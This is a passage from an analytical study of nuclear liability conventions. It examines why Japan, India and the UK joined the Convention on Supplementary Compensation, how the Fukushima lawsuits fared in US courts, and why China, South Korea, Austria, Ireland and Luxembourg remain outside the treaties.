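Much of this division came from putting the exemption in a separate treaty. The same conference adopted the revised Vienna Convention on the same day, and negotiators could in principle have put the exemption there, though the Vienna members might not have accepted an exemption for one country. If the United States had then joined both that convention and the Joint Protocol, it would have had treaty relations with France and most other Paris states. The separate treaty did make a shared fund possible, but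 few states without reactors have joined it.

Other members also conceded unusually little by granting the exemption, because American law already resembled the conventions. It had strict liability, compulsory insurance and a rule that the operator's cover pays, so other members accepted a different legal route to nearly the same result. They would have conceded much more if the United States, the largest nuclear state, had offered victims little under its own law.

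## Why Japan, India and the United Kingdom joined late

Japan, India and the United Kingdom all ran reactors for decades before they joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC). Japan ratified it in January 2015 and India in February 2016, and neither had belonged to a nuclear liability convention before. The UK, which acceded in October 2025, was already in the Paris and Brussels system. The three governments had different reasons for joining late. Some of the explanations for Japan's delay can be tested against the dates.

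### Japan before the lawsuits

Japanese law already made the operator strictly and solely liable, with no cap. In *原子力損害の補完的な補償に関する条約（ＣＳＣ）締結に向けて*, Hattori (2014), head of Japan's nuclear industry association, says the government had seen no urgent need for a treaty because Japan had a strong compensation scheme of its own, damage was unlikely to cross its borders, and its neighbours had not joined. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA 2014) also mentions the lack of land borders. The government had also argued that an accident in Japan was highly unlikely, according to a report in the Asahi newspaper that Ishiguro (2012) summarised for Reuters.

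The Fukushima accident of March 2011 disproved only the last of these arguments. Japan still had no land borders, its neighbours were still outside the CSC, and its national scheme was paying claims with government help.

Japanese officials had also begun to favour the CSC before the accident. *Japan to Continue Deliberating Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2008), a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, reported that Japan saw no need to join immediately but considered the CSC its "realistic future choice".

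Eight months after the Fukushima accident, Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) set out the case for joining the CSC in *原子力損害賠償に関する条約について* (2011). The first benefit it listed was legal channeling, which would protect Japanese manufacturers that exported nuclear plants. It also noted that the United States had ratified the CSC and that the shared fund might attract other Asian countries. The treaty also suited Japanese law, partly because both exempt the operator after an exceptional natural disaster.

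In February 2012 the Asahi reported that the Japanese government had decided to join, possibly in the fiscal year starting that April, and that the United States had asked it to. Nobody on the American relief mission had sued at that point.

### The Fukushima suits in American courts

People who blamed the Fukushima accident for their injuries or losses brought five lawsuits in US federal courts, in California, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia. Most of the known plaintiffs were American sailors. Their ships, including the aircraft carrier USS Ronald Reagan, reached the coast near Fukushima on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, to deliver aid in Operation Tomodachi. According to their complaint, the ships moved further away two days later, after officers on the carrier detected radioactive contamination.

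In December 2012 the first group of sailors sued the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), in San Diego. UPI (2013) reported that they accused TEPCO of lying about how much radiation had escaped. They also alleged that the Japanese government had conspired with the company. Judge Janis Sammartino dismissed the complaint in November 2013 because she would have had to examine military decisions and messages between the two governments. She let the sailors revise it, and they then accused TEPCO of negligence. They sought damages and a billion-dollar fund for medical monitoring.

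On 28 October 2014 Sammartino allowed the revised case to go ahead. Insurance Journal (2014) quotes her finding that Japan was an adequate place to sue but that an American court would be more convenient. The sailors then added four manufacturers as defendants. A later court order on Justia names them as General Electric (GE), EBASCO, Toshiba and Hitachi. GE had designed the reactors.

Japanese law would have barred the claims against all four manufacturers. But no liability treaty was in force between Japan and the United States at the time of the accident, so American judges had no duty to follow Japan's channeling rule or leave the case to Japan's courts. They could still dismiss it at their discretion. One ground was international comity, the respect courts may show another country's laws and courts. Another was *forum non conveniens*, which lets a judge dismiss a case that a foreign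 court could hear more conveniently.

Even so, TEPCO and GE argued that the CSC's rule on exclusive jurisdiction applied to cases already in progress when the treaty took effect in April 2015. They accepted that the CSC fund could not pay for Fukushima. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel rejected the argument in *Lindsay Cooper, et al v. Tokyo Electric Power Co* (2017). The treaty gives jurisdiction to the state where an accident "occurs", and the judges thought the present tense pointed to future accidents. They also saw exclusive jurisdiction as something states receive in exchange for setting up the fund, so a defendant could not claim it for an accident that the fund did not cover.

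The two governments disagreed about what the court should do. Japan wanted the case dismissed, though its brief did not rely on the CSC. It feared that foreign courts would treat similar victims differently and disrupt a scheme it was paying for. It also pointed out that TEPCO was worth suing only because the Japanese government had kept it solvent.

The US government supported letting the case continue for the time being. It argued that exclusive jurisdiction was part of a bargain that also included more certain compensation for victims. The judges reasoned that countries would have less incentive to join the CSC before an accident if American courts gave them exclusive jurisdiction anyway. They called it a close case but let the suit proceed, and described Japan as the "poster child" for why reluctant countries should join.

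More suits followed in August 2017, when about 150 Americans, including sailors, sought 5 billion dollars (The Japan Times, 2017). In March 2018, about 200 people sought at least 1 billion dollars in California and the District of Columbia (The Japan Times, 2018).

Japanese victims also sued in the United States, where four people and six businesses from Fukushima Prefecture brought a case against GE in Massachusetts. They sought to represent more than 150,000 citizens and hundreds of businesses, and asked for punitive damages. In April 2020 the First Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because the plaintiffs could get an adequate hearing in Japan (*Imamura v. General Electric Co*, 2020).

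By then Sammartino had dismissed the sailors' original California case and the 2018 one. Courthouse News reports that she called the March 2019 decision a "close call". According to a summary by midpage (2019), she had no jurisdiction over TEPCO in the newer case because the claims did not arise from the company's limited dealings with California.

The claims against GE depended on whether California or Japanese law applied. California law would have made GE strictly liable for a defective design, whereas Japanese law made only TEPCO liable. In *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power Co* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that both places had a legitimate interest, California in compensating its residents and Japan in protecting companies that took part in its nuclear industry. It concluded that ignoring Japan's law would harm Japan's interest more than ignoring California's law would harm California's,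 so it applied Japanese law, which ended the sailors' claims against GE. Because Japanese law also governed the claims against TEPCO, the court upheld their dismissal on grounds of comity, leaving the sailors free to sue in Japan.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the sailors' appeal on 29 March 2021, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rings Eight Bells and Ends Navy Sailor Fukushima Suit* (2021). The last two of the five suits were dismissed on 20 May 2021, almost eight and a half years after the first sailors sued. Neither the sailors' original case nor the Massachusetts one produced a ruling on whether the defendants had caused the plaintiffs' losses.

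TEPCO and GE got much of the protection that a treaty would have given them, but late and at the judges' discretion. Japan's generosity to victims probably helped. The Ninth Circuit took account of the government's large compensation programme, and TEPCO's liability had no cap. A country with a low cap might find it harder to persuade an American judge to send American victims to its courts.

### Which explanation fits the dates

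| Date | Japan and the CSC | The sailors' first suit |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Ministry sets out the case for joining | |
| February 2012 | Asahi reports a decision to join | |
| December 2012 | | Sailors sue TEPCO |
| 1 November 2013 | Foreign minister says a bill may follow in early 2014 | |
| Late November 2013 | | Judge dismisses the first version |
| 24 October 2014 | Cabinet approves the treaty | |
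| 28 October 2014 | | Judge lets the revised version proceed |
| 19 November 2014 | Parliament approves the treaty | |
| 15 January 2015 | Japan ratifies | |

If the Asahi's report was right, Japan made its original decision at least ten months before the first lawsuit, so the lawsuits cannot explain it. The ruling that let the sailors continue their case cannot explain the bill either, because the cabinet had approved the bill four days earlier. Joining the convention also could not protect TEPCO from suits already under way, as the company learned in 2017.

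The suits may also have made foreign companies' worries about working at the Fukushima plant more pressing. On 1 November 2013 the foreign minister, Fumio Kishida, said that Japan wanted to join so that foreign companies could help decommission and clean up the plant (The Japan Times, 2013). Those companies feared that an accident during the work could expose them to lawsuits abroad and to punitive damages. The sailors' case, then almost a year old, had shown that American lawyers would bring such claims. The CSC could ease these fears because its rules would cover any new accident at the plant.

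Kishida had told the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, about Japan's plans the day before. American companies had an interest in the work, and Carrier Management (2013) named the Californian company Kurion as one firm the treaty would affect. Hattori, too, gave decommissioning as his first reason for supporting the treaty. Companies that had cleaned up after earlier accidents such as Three Mile Island had the skills Japan needed, but they wanted less risk of being sued.

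Decommissioning is therefore a good explanation for why the government took the bill to parliament in 2014, after missing the timetable the Asahi had reported. It is less convincing as the original motive, because the ministry's 2011 paper had started with exports. The Japan Times (2015) also linked ratification to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's efforts to sell reactors abroad, including in talks with India. Critics objected that the treaty would make exports easier while questions about the meltdowns remained unanswered. The government had a reason to emphasise the clean-up, because it was easier to defend in public than reactor sales.

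The fund offered too little money to matter much. The Japan Times (2014) reported that Japan would contribute up to 4 billion yen after an accident elsewhere and could receive up to 7 billion yen (about 60 million dollars) after one at home. The 7 billion yen is less than 0.1 percent of what the government had committed for Fukushima by 2021.

Japan also had diplomatic reasons for joining. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2014 paper *原子力損害の補完的な補償に関する条約* noted that every other G8 member had joined a liability convention, except Canada, which had so far only signed one. At a meeting that October, a deputy foreign minister said Japan would encourage its neighbours to join too (Cabinet Secretariat, *原子力損害賠償制度の見直しに関する副大臣等会議（第３回）議事概要*, 2014). When Japan ratified, its ambassador said the accident had given the country a responsibility to help build a global regime (World Nuclear News, *Japan joins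 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*).

The dates best fit a combination of causes. Officials already leaned towards the CSC, and the accident and an American request led to a decision to join. The need for foreign help at Fukushima then gave the government a reason to act on that decision. The lawsuits probably strengthened that reason, but there is no sign that they started the process.

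### India's promise

India pledged in 2008 to join the CSC, as part of the diplomacy that opened nuclear trade with it after decades of restrictions. It ratified the convention more than seven years later.

India's main difficulty was a 2010 law that let an operator recover compensation from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused an accident. This went further than the CSC's annex allows, and foreign suppliers objected. India ratified the CSC without repealing the law. The SHANTI Act of December 2025 removed the broader right, bringing Indian law closer to the CSC's principles, as the World Nuclear Association notes.

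### The United Kingdom

The UK deposited its instrument of accession with the IAEA on 3 October 2025, and the CSC took effect for it on 1 January 2026. The UK was the first Paris Convention state to join, though Italy had signed years earlier.

The British government gave its reasons for joining in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. It wanted to give private investors more confidence in new nuclear projects while it was planning the Sizewell C power station and a series of small reactors. It also wanted to protect supply-chain companies from claims and to reduce the risk that decommissioning would take longer or cost more. British exporters would get the same protection when they worked in other countries in the convention.

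The Paris Convention already protected suppliers from claims in the courts of other Paris states, so the benefit of joining the CSC came from treaty relations with its 11 existing members. The United States was the most important of these for litigation. After the 2017 Fukushima ruling, the law firm Pillsbury had used a British plant to illustrate the risk that a US court might hear a claim if an accident there harmed an American. The CSC now requires American courts to leave such a claim to British ones. The memorandum does not mention the Fukushima cases, so it is unclear how much they influenced the government.

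Joining was cheap for the UK. The government expected to contribute about 6.6 million pounds if an accident in another member state triggered the shared fund, which nobody had yet called on. For an accident in the UK, the fund would provide about 120 million pounds. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that the government might have to pay British victims up to that amount but could recover all except its own 6.6 million from the other members.

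The legal changes were modest too, because the UK keeps its Paris Convention rules. Parliament had passed the main legislation in the Energy Act 2023, and ministers made minor technical changes in 2025. The government also planned to opt out of the treaty's dispute procedures, as the United States had done.

British officials had been in contact with the CSC's members for some time. The UK was one of eight non-members invited to a meeting in Tokyo in June 2023 about attracting more countries, according to MEXT's *原子力損害の補完的な補償に関する条約（CSC）第3回締約国・署名国会合 結果概要* (2023). The others were Brazil, Cambodia, China, Malaysia, Thailand, Uruguay and Vietnam. Indonesia, Lithuania and the Philippines, which had signed but not ratified, also took part. Of these 11 countries, only the UK had joined by April 2026.

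No other state had joined the CSC since the UK by then. That month the UK told the other Paris Convention members about its accession, according to the NEA's *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* (2026). It is too early to tell whether any of them will also join.

### What moved the three governments

| | Japan | India | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
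| Accident experience | Fukushima, four years before ratification | No reactor accident on that scale | No recent major accident |
| Supplier demands | Protection for exporters and foreign clean-up firms | Protection for foreign reactor suppliers | Protection for investors, suppliers and exporters |
| Lawsuits abroad | Under way from December 2012 | No apparent role | A possible risk in US courts |
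| Cost after an accident abroad | Up to ¥4 billion | A share set by the CSC's formula | About £6.6 million |
| Diplomatic bargain | A request from the United States | A promise made while opening nuclear trade | None in the stated reasons |

Protecting suppliers was the only consideration that mattered in all three countries. Japan and the UK wanted to protect their own exporters as well as companies working at home, while India needed to reassure foreign companies that might sell it reactors. Japan was the only one of the three that an accident helped persuade to join. Even there, the concern that reached parliament was largely about companies, because Japanese victims could already claim compensation with no upper limit.

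India's experience suggests that a diplomatic bargain can secure a promise more easily than a change in the law. India benefited from nuclear trade long before it ratified, so it was under less pressure to act quickly. Ratification did not settle the suppliers' main complaint, which took almost ten more years to resolve.

The American strategy of using lawsuits as leverage has produced few results so far. Pillsbury counted ten members in its 2017 summary of the CSC, and only Benin, which has no reactors, and the UK have joined since. The threat of lawsuits also weakened in 2020, when the Ninth Circuit applied Japan's channeling law in GE's favor without relying on a treaty. A government with a similar law can now hope for the same result, though its companies might have to spend years in court to get it.

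Cost did not stop any of the three countries from joining, but the amounts were small. Japan and the United Kingdom had little to change in their laws, and India, whose law had a real conflict with the treaty, ratified before resolving the conflict. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how a government would respond if joining required a large payment or an immediate and unpopular change in its law.

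These cases also cannot show how often the same pressures fail, because all three countries eventually joined. Other governments may have heard the same requests from suppliers and the United States and decided to stay out. Each of the three countries also faced several pressures at once, so it is impossible to say which would have been enough alone. Testing this requires looking at states with large nuclear industries and exports that still have not joined, most importantly China and South Korea.

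## China and South Korea, reactor states in no convention

China and South Korea operate 84 of the 93 reactors outside the liability conventions, and both build reactors abroad. Japan, India and the United Kingdom joined the CSC partly because suppliers wanted protection from lawsuits. China and South Korea gave suppliers much of that protection through national law and stayed out of the treaties.

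### China's two replies

China has no nuclear liability act. Its detailed rules come from two short letters in which the State Council, the Chinese cabinet, answered questions from the nuclear authorities. *Compensating Nuclear Damage in China* (Liu and Faure, 2012) calls them the two critical documents on the subject. According to Hu Bangda (2023), in *民法典核损害责任规范的适用及疏漏弥补*, the Daya Bay plant, a joint project with France, prompted the first letter, and talks on buying American and French reactor technology prompted the second. The State Council modelled both on the Paris and Vienna conventions.

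*The State Council's Written Reply Relating to Nuclear Third Party Liability* (1986) made the operator solely liable, up to 18 million yuan. That was between 5 and 6 million dollars at the time, close to the face value of the 1963 Vienna minimum. The state would add up to 300 million yuan. Victims had three years to claim after learning of the damage, and no more than ten after the accident. They could sue only in the Chinese court for the place where the accident happened.

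The *Official Reply of the State Council to Questions on the Liabilities* (2007) raised the operator's cap to 300 million yuan and the state's maximum to 800 million. The State Council can approve more after an extraordinary accident. Power plant operators must buy enough insurance to cover their liability before they start operating. The reply also added environmental damage to the harm covered and left natural disasters off its list of exemptions.

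The wording suggests that the state's 800 million is added to the operator's 300 million, for a total of 1.1 billion yuan. A 2012 comparison by JAIF instead gives 800 million as the most victims could receive. The table uses the higher total and assumes 7 yuan to the dollar.

| | Amount | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese operator | 300 million yuan | 43 |
| Chinese state, maximum | 800 million yuan | 114 |
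| Both together | 1.1 billion yuan | 157 |
| CSC minimum | SDR 300 million | 420 |

A Chinese operator is therefore liable for up to about a tenth of the CSC minimum, and state money brings the total to a little over a third. The gap with other countries has also grown. In JAIF's comparison, the French cap was less than three times the Chinese one. It is now more than fifteen times as high, because France has raised its cap and China has not changed its own since 2007.

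### The Atomic Energy Law

The 2007 reply ended by telling the drafters of a future Atomic Energy Law to include these rules, together with time limits and jurisdiction. According to NPC Observer's *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the law had first appeared in a five-year plan of the eighth Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which sat in the 1990s. The legislature adopted the law on 12 September 2025, and it took effect on 15 January 2026.

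China's Atomic Energy Law has 62 articles, and only Article 57 deals specifically with compensation for nuclear damage. Its single sentence requires the state to establish a liability system for nuclear damage and to handle damage from nuclear accidents under the law and the relevant state rules. It sets no amounts, time limits or rules on courts, so the 2007 reply remains the source of the caps. Article 58 adds only that anyone who breaks the Atomic Energy Law and causes damage is liable under other laws.

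China's caps have a weak legal basis. The Civil Code lets a dangerous business rely on a liability cap if a "law" provides one, unless the business acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The nuclear caps are in a cabinet letter, and Hu notes that no law contains them. Hu also finds that the code's article on nuclear accidents covers harm to people and property but not to the environment. Claims for environmental harm may therefore fall under another chapter, which has no cap. Chinese courts have ordered polluters to pay more than 100 million yuan in such cases, so a nuclear operator could owe far more than 300 million yuan after a serious accident.

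China may still pass a separate compensation law. In May 2025, Chen Guogang, an official in the legislature's legal affairs commission, told an IAEA mission that China was still considering legislation on civil liability for nuclear damage (IAEA, 2025).

### Why China stays out

China does not appear to have publicly explained why it stays out of the conventions. The gazette of the National People's Congress Standing Committee (2025) reprints the government's explanation of the Atomic Energy Law and three committee reports on the drafts. The explanation has one line on nuclear damage. The committee reports discuss fusion, cyberattacks and retaliation against foreign trade restrictions, but not compensation. None of the four documents mentions the liability conventions.

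The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* (2026) show that China belongs to the conventions on nuclear safety, early notification of accidents and emergency assistance. A general dislike of nuclear treaties therefore cannot explain why it stays outside the liability conventions. China has accepted a treaty duty to warn its neighbours of an accident, but not one to compensate them. Its membership of the safety convention also meets one of the CSC's entry conditions.

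Chinese scholars mostly discuss which treaty would suit China. Yang (2022), in *Searching for a Trans-Boundary Nuclear Liability Regime*, argues that the Paris and Vienna conventions have little to offer China and Southeast Asia, because most member states are too far away for an accident in one region to harm the other. The argument is weaker for the Vienna convention, since Russia belongs to it and borders China. Yang considers two alternatives, the CSC and a regional treaty between China and the Southeast Asian states.

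In *The development of international civil liability legal regime for nuclear damage*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that the CSC is easier to join than the other existing treaties because it is open to nearly every state whose law follows its annex. Hu wants to keep the cap, partly because it would prepare Chinese law for later membership, but does not argue directly for joining. According to Hu, most Chinese scholars accept the principle of a cap but consider the present amount too low.

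Cost is a weak explanation for why China stays outside the conventions. China could comply by raising the operator's cap to SDR 150 million (about 1.5 billion yuan) and promising an equal amount from public funds. That would add about 260 million dollars to today's total, payable only after an accident. By comparison, the eight reactors that China approved in the summer of 2026 should attract more than 25 billion dollars of investment, according to *China makes major nuclear expansion move, adds four new projects* (Stojkovski, 2026).

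China's contribution to the CSC fund would also be modest. If its 58 reactors have the same average output as the 52 that Yang counted in 2021, their thermal capacity is about 166,000 megawatts. At SDR 300 per megawatt, China would owe around SDR 50 million, or 70 million dollars, after an accident in another member state, plus a smaller amount based on its United Nations assessment.

A better explanation, though only an inference, is that China would give more than it received by joining. Wind and sea currents can carry contamination from its coastal reactors towards South Korea, so a treaty would oblige it to share limited compensation with foreign victims. In return, Chinese victims would gain firmer claims against Japan, but none against South Korea unless it joined too. Foreign suppliers could have changed China's decision, but they accepted the two replies, and China now builds mainly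 its own designs. Politics may also matter. The South Korean researcher Lee Dae-sung (2015), in *원자력손해보충배상협약(CSC) 체제 대응을 위한 제언*, described China as lukewarm towards a system led by the United States.

### South Korea's law and the CSC debate

South Korea's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Act* (1969), as amended to December 2015, makes the operator strictly and solely liable, up to SDR 300 million. The cap does not apply if the operator causes the damage intentionally or recklessly. Claims for death and injury expire after 30 years and other claims after ten, as in the 1997 Vienna Convention.

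Operators must either make a deposit or hold both insurance and an indemnity agreement, under which the government covers losses that the insurance does not. A decree sets the amount of cover, and Lee reports that the government had recently raised it to the full SDR 300 million for commercial reactors. If the damage exceeds the cover, the government must give the operator any aid it needs, within limits the National Assembly approves.

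This is close to what the CSC requires. Lee pointed out that South Korea would still have to guarantee SDR 300 million for every installation, including research reactors, and decide who would pay its contribution to the fund. It would also have to recognise the jurisdiction of foreign courts. The act seems to conflict with the CSC on claims against suppliers too, which Lee did not list. It lets an operator recover money from a supplier guilty of gross negligence, while the CSC allows this only under a written contract or against an individual who meant to cause damage. India's law gives operators a broader version of this right, which led to a dispute with suppliers.

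The United States has raised CSC membership with South Korea since October 2008, when the subject went on the agenda of the two countries' joint committee on nuclear energy. Soon after Japan joined the CSC, Lee, who worked at the state-funded Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, set out the arguments about South Korea joining.

| For joining | Against joining |
|---|---|
| After an accident at home, the fund could provide about SDR 125 million | After an accident abroad, South Korea would owe about SDR 18 million |
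| Exporters would no longer have to negotiate protection in each contract | South Korean victims would have to sue in the country of the accident |
| Closer cooperation with the United States and Japan | China, the likeliest source of damage from abroad, is not a member |
| A stronger position to persuade reactor buyers to join | Private insurers might not cover environmental and economic losses |

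If South Korea had an accident, it could receive about seven times what it would pay into the fund for one accident abroad. Lee cautioned that whether this makes the fund a good bargain also depends on how likely accidents are in each country. If the fund had many members, South Korea might have to pay several times before it received anything.

China's absence makes joining less useful to South Korea but no more burdensome. South Korea would still gain treaty relations with Japan, its other neighbour with a large reactor fleet, and Japanese operators have unlimited liability. Lee cautiously recommended that the government set up a body of ministries, operators and exporters to prepare for membership, and use diplomacy to bring China in too.

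*Legal Policy Study on Nuclear Liability Principle of Nuclear Operator* (Lee and Bang, 2018) describes a bill in South Korea's parliament to abolish the SDR 300 million cap. The bill followed the Fukushima accident, a 2016 earthquake at Gyeongju and the arrival of a new government that wanted less nuclear power. Unlimited liability would not prevent South Korea from joining the CSC, since Japan has it and is a member. But a government under pressure to make operators pay more had little reason to pursue a treaty that protects suppliers.

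South Korea also seems less involved in the CSC's diplomacy than China. The list that MEXT published for the members' 2023 meeting in Tokyo included China but not South Korea.

### Pakistan, South Africa and Iran

South Africa, Pakistan and Iran, the other three reactor states outside the conventions, have nine reactors in total. None of the three states was on the list for the Tokyo meeting. When INLEX compared South Africa's law with the revised treaties, the law went further than they required, so low standards do not explain the country's absence. Pakistan buys its reactors from China, and Iran bought its only one from Russia, so neither has had to satisfy the American and Japanese suppliers that care most about the CSC. That may explain why these two states have felt little pressure to join, but it is not an official reason.

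### Exporting reactors without a treaty

Article 49 of China's Atomic Energy Law commits the state to encouraging exports of nuclear power equipment and services. As with Rosatom, Chinese suppliers get most of a convention's protection from the buyer's membership, whatever their own nationality, so promoting exports doesn't give China a strong reason to join.

South Korea's largest completed export project is the four-reactor plant at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, built by a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO). The UAE belongs to the 1997 Vienna Convention, the Joint Protocol and the CSC. If an accident at Barakah harmed an Indian or a Romanian, courts in India and Romania would have to leave the case to the Emirati courts. KEPCO would have the same protection there as an American supplier, even though South Korea doesn't contribute to the CSC fund.

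The one gap in KEPCO's protection is in its home courts. South Korea has no treaty duty to turn away a claim over Barakah, and its own nuclear liability act covers only accidents in South Korean territory and waters. A Korean judge might apply Emirati law and dismiss the claim, as the Ninth Circuit did when it applied Japanese law to General Electric, but KEPCO would be relying on the judge's choice of law. The United States joined the CSC largely to close this gap for its own suppliers.

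China's reactors in Pakistan are a harder test, because neither country belongs to any convention. China supplied all six of Pakistan's operating reactors, including two of its Hualong One design near Karachi. It did so even though Indian courts could hear a claim against the Chinese supplier if an accident at one of them harmed people in India. India's CSC membership would not prevent such a claim, because Pakistan is not a member.

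The risk probably looks smaller to a Chinese state company than to an American one. The Chinese company may have few assets in India, and no treaty obliges China to enforce an Indian judgment. Foreign claimants are also unlikely to seek out Chinese courts as they do American ones. A private supplier with property in many countries would have more reason to insist that the buyer join a convention first.

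Joint exports could put more pressure on South Korea to join the CSC. In September 2026 it signed an agreement with the United States and Japan to cooperate on small reactors. *New nuclear alliance is formed between three major countries* (nuclear-news, 2026) presented the agreement as an alternative to Chinese and Russian suppliers. South Korea is the only one of the three outside the CSC. American and Japanese companies will want buyers to belong to it, but they do not need South Korea to join in order to be protected in the buyer's courts.

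### An accident on China's coast

Global Times' *China's environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026) reports that 65 Chinese reactors had obtained operating permits by October 2026. China Daily reported eight reactors as approved in August 2026, including units at Laiyang in Shandong and Zhuanghe in Liaoning. Both provinces face the Korean peninsula across the Yellow Sea.

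Suppose the Laiyang plant is running and an accident contaminates the sea. The accident causes 2.8 billion yuan of damage in China and 1.2 billion in South Korea and Japan, mostly to fishing and shellfish farms.

A South Korean oyster farmer could try to sue in Shandong. Under the 2007 reply, a treaty between China and the victim's country would govern damage abroad, but China has no such treaty with South Korea or Japan. Without a treaty, the reply applies "the principle of reciprocity". Yang points out that nobody knows what this means if the other country's law differs from China's.

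South Korea's law makes the answer even less certain, because it allows the country to deny or reduce compensation to people from countries that deny or restrict compensation to South Koreans. China would therefore look at how South Korea treats Chinese victims, and South Korea would look at how China treats Korean ones. Both countries could end up compensating each other's victims, or both could refuse.

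| | Chinese victims recover | Foreign victims recover |
|---|---|---|
| Today, if the court treats everyone equally | 28% | 28% |
| Today, if the court excludes foreigners | 39% | Nothing |
| All three countries in the CSC, before the fund pays | 74% | 74% |

The first two rows divide 1.1 billion yuan, and the third divides the CSC minimum, about 2.9 billion yuan. The CSC fund would add to the amount in the third row. If the fund provided SDR 125 million, the amount Lee estimated in 2015, it could cover the foreign victims' remaining losses in full, because half of the fund is reserved for victims outside the country of the accident.

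The farmer could also sue at home, and sue the plant's suppliers too, because China's channeling rule does not bind a South Korean court. But the Korean act would not cover an accident in China, so the farmer would depend on ordinary tort law or on whichever foreign law the court chose. A judgment might also be hard to enforce in China.

Japanese victims would be in much the same position, even though Japan belongs to the CSC. The CSC's fund pays only for accidents for which a member state's operator is liable, so it would pay them nothing after an accident in China. For the same reason, South Korea would not help its own victims of such an accident by joining without China. China's decision whether to join therefore matters most, although China has the least to gain from joining.

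### Can similar national laws replace a treaty?

Liu, Wang and colleagues observe that nobody has yet used the liability conventions to compensate victims of a major accident. Japan belonged to none of them in 2011, but followed most of their principles when it compensated victims of Fukushima. On this view, a treaty adds little if China and South Korea adopt the same principles.

This is a good argument about victims at home, because South Koreans harmed by a South Korean reactor would gain little from the CSC except a share of the fund. It also holds to some extent abroad, since American judges eventually deferred to Japan's law though no treaty required it.

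But Fukushima is weak evidence about accidents that cross a border, because most of the compensated losses were in Japan. Even so, the suits in American courts took more than eight years to end. China could hardly expect the same deference for its law, which caps the operator's liability at 43 million dollars and makes foreigners' claims depend on reciprocity without defining it.

Chernobyl is the closer comparison for China's neighbours. Without a treaty, foreign victims had to rely on ordinary law or help from their own governments. Better national laws would have increased the compensation available but could not have given them an enforceable right to a share.

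A narrower treaty might be easier to agree on. Under the 2007 reply, any agreement between China and the country concerned already takes priority, so China, South Korea and Japan could promise equal treatment and name one court to hear claims without joining a worldwide system. Russia accepted a limited version of this with Finland. Such an agreement would protect the people most likely to be harmed by an accident on China's coast, though it would not prevent claims against suppliers in other countries.

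## Austria, Ireland and Luxembourg, states without reactors that stay out

Austria, Ireland and Luxembourg do not belong to any nuclear liability convention. Unlike China and South Korea, they have no power reactors, so a convention would mainly affect what their residents could claim after an accident elsewhere.

Austria and Luxembourg signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf, but voters rejected its start-up in a 1978 referendum, and a ban on nuclear power followed (OECD NEA 2020). Luxembourg abandoned a planned reactor at Remerschen. Without an industry to protect, neither government had much reason to limit operators' liability.

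### What the governments have said

In *Nuclear liability*, the Austrian environment ministry (BMLUK) gives three main reasons for not ratifying the conventions: the caps on liability, legal channeling and the rule that victims must sue where the operator is. Austria campaigns internationally to change these rules, but the ministry admits it "can hardly count on allies".

Channeling alone might not have kept Austria out. Austria, Germany and Greece made a reservation to the Paris Convention that let them keep other companies liable, provided the operator's insurance or public money covered those companies (Al Maadeed 2021, *The Nuclear Civil Liability Regimes and the Path Forward*). This arrangement resembles American economic channeling. Germany, which made the same reservation, ratified the convention. The other two objections are harder to meet. Austria could have left its own operators'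 liability unlimited, but it could not change its neighbours' caps.

Luxembourg's government gave the fullest explanation, in a memorandum to parliament printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi sur la responsabilité civile en matière de dommages* (2017). It argued that the conventions exist to limit the industry's financial risk. It also objected that victims would have to sue abroad, with problems of language, cost and distance, and that the caps were too low, the time limits too short and the kinds of damage covered too narrow. The government added that Luxembourg might have to help pay for accidents it could never cause.

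Some of these objections have weakened since 2022, when the revised Paris Convention began allowing 30 years for injury claims and covering environmental damage. The complaint about paying for others was never strong, because the Paris Convention has no shared fund. Under the Brussels formula, a state with no reactors and 1% of the members' GDP (more than Luxembourg's share) would owe about €1 million after an accident. In return, its residents could share in up to €800 million of public money after an accident in France.

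Roughly a quarter of all states without power reactors have joined the conventions, and they make up 41 of the 67 members. The memorandum also claimed that almost all non-nuclear countries stay out, which overstates the pattern.

Irish ministers have said much less. In *Ratification of OECD Convention* (1964), a record of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, the external affairs minister mentioned a possible conflict between the Paris Convention and Irish law. In the Oireachtas' *Convention on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1988), the energy minister was concerned that Ireland could not claim under the conventions, but said none was "ideal from our point of view". An answer in the Oireachtas' *Nuclear Third Party Liability* (1989) mentioned unspecified shortcomings for non-nuclear countries.

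In a list of treaties published by the Oireachtas (1998), the Irish government said it would reconsider the older conventions and was reviewing the two new ones from 1997. In 2016 it was still gathering evidence, and commissioned a study of accident costs partly to help it decide whether to join. Ireland has been reconsidering for more than fifty years, which looks more like a decision no government has had to make than a refusal to join.

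### The Austrian act

Austria wrote its objections into its own law, the Atomic Liability Act. As Hinteregger explains in *The new Austrian act on third party liability for nuclear damage*, the act took effect on 1 January 1999 and replaced a 1964 law, which had accepted legal channeling. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Federal Act on Civil Liability for Damage Caused by Radioactivity* (1998) provides an English translation of the new act.

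Under Austria's nuclear liability act, the operator is liable even without fault, and there is no overall cap. The only limit is €40,600 per person on claims for earnings lost because of preventive measures or the danger of radiation. If someone with an illness of the kind radiation causes shows a strong possibility that they were exposed, the defendant has to show that the radiation probably did not cause it. Victims can also demand information from any operator whose plant might have been the source, although the operator can refuse on grounds of trade secrets or excessive cost.

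Victims may also sue the operator's suppliers, who serve as a backup if suing the operator fails. A supplier escapes liability only by proving that a judgment against the operator will come within a reasonable time, that the victim can enforce it, and that the operator has enough money to pay.

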